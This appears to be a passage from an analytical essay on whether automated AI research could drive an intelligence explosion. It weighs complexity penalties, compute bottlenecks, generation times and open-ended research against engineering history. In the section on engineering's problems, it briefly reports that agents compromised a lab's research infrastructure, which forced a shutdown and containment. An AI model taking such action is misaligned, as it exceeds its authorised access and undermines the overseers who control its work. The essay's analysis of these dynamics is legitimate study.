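The most serious weakness is probably that research effort includes staff but not the computing used for experiments. If experimental computing grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's total spending did, and mattered as much as staff, research effort would have grown about 3.1-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the efficiency return would be 0.82. On fixed hardware, only labour would grow, which would halve that return unless better software also reduced the computing needed for experiments.

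### Counting complexity twice

Any complexity penalty that AI researchers faced has already lowered estimates of r such as 1.07, because these estimates come from the record of real AI research. Models and the code that trains them became much more complex over those years, and the time researchers spent making the parts work together was part of their research effort. Lowering an estimate because complexity made fighters more expensive would therefore count that penalty twice.

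Suppose λ is 1 and measured β is 0.93, which gives an r of 1.07. Suppose also that complexity accounts for 0.33 of that β.

| | β | r |
|---|---|---|
| Without any complexity penalty | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| As measured | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| With the same penalty deducted again | 1.26 | 0.79 |

The second deduction would turn a slowly accelerating loop into one that dies out, without any new evidence about AI.

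These estimates all assume that β stays constant. If the penalty grows with scale, so that each added part causes more trouble than the last, the estimates would be too high for future systems and an extra deduction would be justified. Fighters show some sign of this, since their performance rose faster than their cost at first and more slowly later. Returns for chips also seem to have fallen well below their long-run average of about 5. Aerospace is therefore more useful as a warning that r may decline than as a guide to how much to subtract from it today.

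The historical data also leave out some costs, which justifies a further deduction. OpenAI's pauses and safety reviews began after the period the estimates cover. Counts of published authors miss many of the engineers who turn research results into working products, so Ho and Whitfill's figures may include less of the integration cost than Tadepalli's, which use company staff.

Nobody has yet shown that the penalty in AI research is growing. If the penalty were growing steeply, the faster fall in OpenAI's loss and the faster progress at Anthropic would be surprising, but research effort also grew quickly. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running automated researchers. With several years of these figures, economists could estimate r for each period and see whether it falls as the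 systems become more complex.

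## Which causes of rising cost automated research would remove

Past estimates of r already include the effect of complexity in slowing human researchers. Automation changes r only by removing some causes of rising cost and leaving others. The table below lists nine causes from the earlier cases and shows whether each acts through duplication (λ), idea difficulty (β) or elapsed time. The last column is a judgement based on those cases.

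| Cause | Clearest case | Acts through | If AI does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce skilled labour | F-35 software, whose security testers lost staff and completed three of nine tests | elapsed time, by limiting research effort (R) | removed |
| Coordination among people | IBM's OS/360, which fell further behind when Brooks added programmers | λ | reduced |
| Small production runs | fighters, which went from 510 a year to 33 | none of these, since it raises only unit cost | absent, since copying software is nearly free |
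| Buyers who ask for more | the F-35, with 130 subsystems to the F-16's 15 | β, since the last few percent of performance cost the most | kept |
| Physical testing | the T-7A's escape system | elapsed time | reduced |
| Verification of interactions | chips, few of which now work at first manufacture | β | reduced |
| Regulation | TSMC's Arizona site, where permits took about twice as long as in Taiwan | elapsed time | kept |
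| Capital equipment | chip factories, where machines are most of the cost | elapsed time, and λ if experiments need the equipment | kept |
| Fewer easy ideas left | transistors, which took 18 times the research effort for the same pace | β | kept |

Scarce labour is the only cause that automation itself would remove completely. None of the three causes that act through β would disappear. Since r = λ/β, removing a cause that only takes up time makes each round of progress faster but doesn't change whether one round produces enough to drive the next.

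Better coordination could raise r directly. If β is 0.6, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.8 raises r from 0.83 to 1.33. Agents don't need meetings, but 20 of Cursor's agents got only as much done as one to three until Lin reorganised them. The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that running large numbers of agents in parallel will bring dramatic gains (Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*). In a Substack note, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that researchers who all use similar AI models will end up with similar ideas. If a thousand copies of one model all propose the same experiment, 999 of the proposals are wasted, however well the copies are organised.

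A rule that covers one class of model may delay work on that class while hardly reducing total research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell 59% in the reinforcement learning the report analysed, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing.

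### When only part of the work gets faster

Suppose design labour takes 60% of a schedule, and the remaining 40% is testing, waiting for equipment and other work that AI does not speed up. If the labour goes ten times faster, it takes 6% of the original schedule. The whole project then takes 46% as long, so it runs about 2.2 times faster.

| Speed of design labour | Speed of the whole project | Share of the new schedule that is other work |
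|---|---|---|
| as before | as before | 40% |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 57% |
| 10 times | 2.2 times | 87% |
| 100 times | 2.46 times | 99% |
| unlimited | 2.5 times | 100% |

The first tenfold increase in the speed of labour makes the project 2.2 times as fast, but the second adds only 13%. Halving the time for the other work, instead of speeding up labour again, would make the project 3.8 times as fast as it was originally.

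The limit of 2.5 assumes that the steps happen one after another and that nobody reorganises them. With cheap labour, a company might exceed it by preparing several runs while it waits for one to finish, or by analysing each result more thoroughly so that it needs fewer experiments.

OpenAI expects a similar shift in its own research, with the least automatable tasks taking up more of its researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks as automation progresses. It divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August 2026, its researchers used agents more for every category of work, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents wrote.

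Success rates are also uneven. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over that period, so researchers may also have got better at choosing what to delegate. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

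### What stays scarce

Even when research labour is abundant, researchers still need computing for experiments, time for long training runs, and ways to tell good results from bad ones. Checking results can quickly become a burden, even in mathematics, where it is easier than in most fields. In October, for example, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others.

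Experiments may already be limiting OpenAI's research. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) points out that in OpenAI's November data, agent use had risen about tenfold since July and code per contributor had also risen steeply, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of computing could explain this, but so could larger experiments, or the use of agents for work that did not lead to experiments. In September, OpenAI had reported that experiments per researcher reached a record in August and that its computing had also grown significantly.

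The effect on r depends on whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, σ (not the σ in Tadepalli's formula). If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace computing. If it is below 1, extra labour eventually achieves nothing without more computing, and at 0 the two are useful only in fixed proportions.

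The table below shows the increase in effective research effort that their equation gives when computing is fixed and the two inputs start with equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no increase | no increase | no increase |

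Whitfill and Wu also worked out when a software intelligence explosion would occur on fixed hardware. In the symbols used here, and with γ for the weight of computing in research, their conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, λ/β must be above 1. This is the usual condition on r.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ)λ/β must be above 1. With γ = 0.5, λ/β must be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the technology advances.

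They find the last condition fairly implausible, because progress could then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one company (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek) in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used more of it per employee. The size of that response indicates how easily one input replaces the other.

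The first specification counts research computing directly. Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a rise of about 2.6% in computing per employee (σ = 2.58). On this estimate, a shortage of computing would not stop an explosion.

The second specification counts experiments near the scale of the largest training runs, so if those runs become ten times larger, a company needs ten times as much computing to do the same number of experiments. It gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

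The two specifications give opposite results because the price of the input falls in one and rises in the other. In both, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. The first uses the price of computing, which was falling, so the growing share implies that companies were substituting computing for labour. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which was rising even relative to wages, so the growing share suggests that companies probably couldn't replace those experiments with labour.

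Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if they calculate computing prices differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold.

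Measuring how well small experiments predict full-scale results would be a better way to settle the question. If researchers can learn the same thing from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same chips. In the second specification, a fixed ability to extrapolate does not affect whether an explosion occurs, but an ability that keeps improving could relieve the shortage. Opus 5.5's efficient use of experimental computing on TasteVal suggests that AI may improve in this way, though nobody has shown that the skill carries over to the largest training runs.

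### How short a generation can get

Even with an r above 1 and plenty of computing, the loop still takes time to go round. Economic models of an intelligence explosion often produce a vertical asymptote, a date before which AI ability would pass every finite level. Ord shows that this requires the generation time to approach zero. The argument has three steps:

1. Each turn of the loop improves AI by a finite amount.
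2. Growth without limit therefore takes infinitely many turns.
3. Infinitely many turns fit into a finite period only if they get shorter quickly enough for their total length to stay finite.

Turns of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to one year. Turns of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also approach zero, but too slowly for their total to stay finite, and larger improvements per turn can't compensate for this. If the turns shorten quickly enough, a fixed improvement per turn is sufficient.

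Suppose the first turn takes 12 months and each later turn takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many turns would then fit into 24 months. If no turn can take less than three months, only four fit into the same period, lasting 12, 6, 3 and 3 months.

Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. One turn of the loop can take seconds for improvements to the software that connects a model to its tools, months for better pretraining, or decades for a successor to EUV lithography. An agent could rewrite its own tools very quickly, but those tools are a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. The fast loops would soon run out of improvements if the slower ones made no progress.

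Engineering history gives little reason to expect generation times to keep falling. The time between fighter generations grew from about seven years to 34, and the time between chip processes from two years to about three. When hardware is fixed, AI developers don't have to wait for an airframe or a factory, but they still have to train each new model and run safety checks.

Progress could be fast even with a minimum generation time. If efficiency doubles every three months, it rises 16-fold in a year, and if it quadruples every three months, it rises 256-fold. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because each year would bring a decade of human progress.

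### The case that engineering's problems carry over

Allen and Greaves made an early version of this argument, which they called the complexity brake. Ord considers a modern version possible, in which a system's growing size or complexity strains it and stops its progress well before any optimum.

Frontier AI systems have many more parts than the first language models did. Developers now combine pretraining with reinforcement learning, give models tools, run them in teams and monitor what they do. OpenAI says that capabilities advance only when every step of research goes right, and that a failure at any step can limit the whole research loop. It also says that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

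Some of these costs come from the automated researchers themselves. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with significant restrictions, and the amount of computing used for training fell sharply while teams changed how they worked. Aircraft factories have no equivalent problem. If each new model needs more containment than the last, some of the extra research capacity will go into supervising the models.

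Naam is pessimistic for a different reason. He argues that progress gets harder and that maintaining its pace takes exponentially more resources. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If his measure of strength is comparable to r, this implies an r of only 0.1 to 0.2, far below most estimates for AI. He also wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, but METR has since published its finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

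### The case that they don't

The best reason to expect a different result for AI is that automated researchers are software, so a company that makes its models more efficient can run more of them on the same chips. Ord notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and Hans Moravec, in 1999, built this feedback into their models before Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek did so in 2026. He considers such a model something of a lower bound, because an AI company could also use research to make each copy more intelligent.

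AI research needs few physical tests, and a computer can score many of its experiments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists several projects in which agents outperformed human experts on automatically scored AI research tasks, such as making small language models train faster.

Training methods may also have far fewer interdependencies than an aircraft. Kurzweil noted that the brain repeats patterns. A large language model similarly repeats one kind of layer many times, so a better layer improves the whole model, much as a better transistor improves a whole chip. OpenAI's estimate that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4 also suggests that developers can condense earlier methods into a manageable recipe.

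According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This finding is the most direct evidence against a steep complexity penalty at present, though it covers only one company and relies heavily on tasks with clear answers.

A training recipe can be compact even though the finished model behaves differently in millions of situations. Developers may therefore find it fairly easy to improve a model but increasingly hard to verify that it is safe. Chip designers had the same problem when automation reduced the work of design much more than the work of checking. In AI, this would make safety testing the most likely source of costs that rise with complexity.

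### Checkable and open-ended research

Most AI research tests have clear answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss how to measure AI that automates AI research. They argue that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with clear answers and on open-ended ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor's better-known argument is that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects on society. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, set out the general view behind it. Their new essay gives the example of a drug that AI discovers quickly but that still has to go through years of clinical trials. Such trials could delay the benefits of AI without slowing AI research, so this argument has little bearing on r.

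The evidence for a gap in research comes mainly from Kirgis and colleagues, whose team includes all three authors. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed hypotheses much like the human researchers', then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes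 on one of the questions.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and two papers are a very small sample. The main runs also used Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models. The study is good evidence of a gap in mid-2026, but a single round of tests can't show that the gap is growing.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers some evidence that it is. He compares the length of task that AI should be able to complete, based on extrapolation from benchmarks, with the length companies see in their own work. He reports that at an 80% success rate, the benchmark figure is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. But the internal figures depend on which tasks the researchers chose, and the benchmark figures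 are themselves estimates converted from another index.

Ord suggests that the gap might last because much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and performance may level off where no such check exists. But researchers at OpenAI are less sure that people will keep their advantage. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers looked at a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to humans, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra.

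Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task that someone can specify. Researchers would still have to decide what to ask for and what to do with the results. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster.

How much this would slow research depends on how much of the work is open-ended. If open-ended work takes up 10% of researchers' time and stays at human speed, research would become ten times faster if AI did everything else instantly. If it takes up 40%, research would become at most 2.5 times faster. Either gain would happen only once, and research would speed up further only if AI also got better at the open-ended work.
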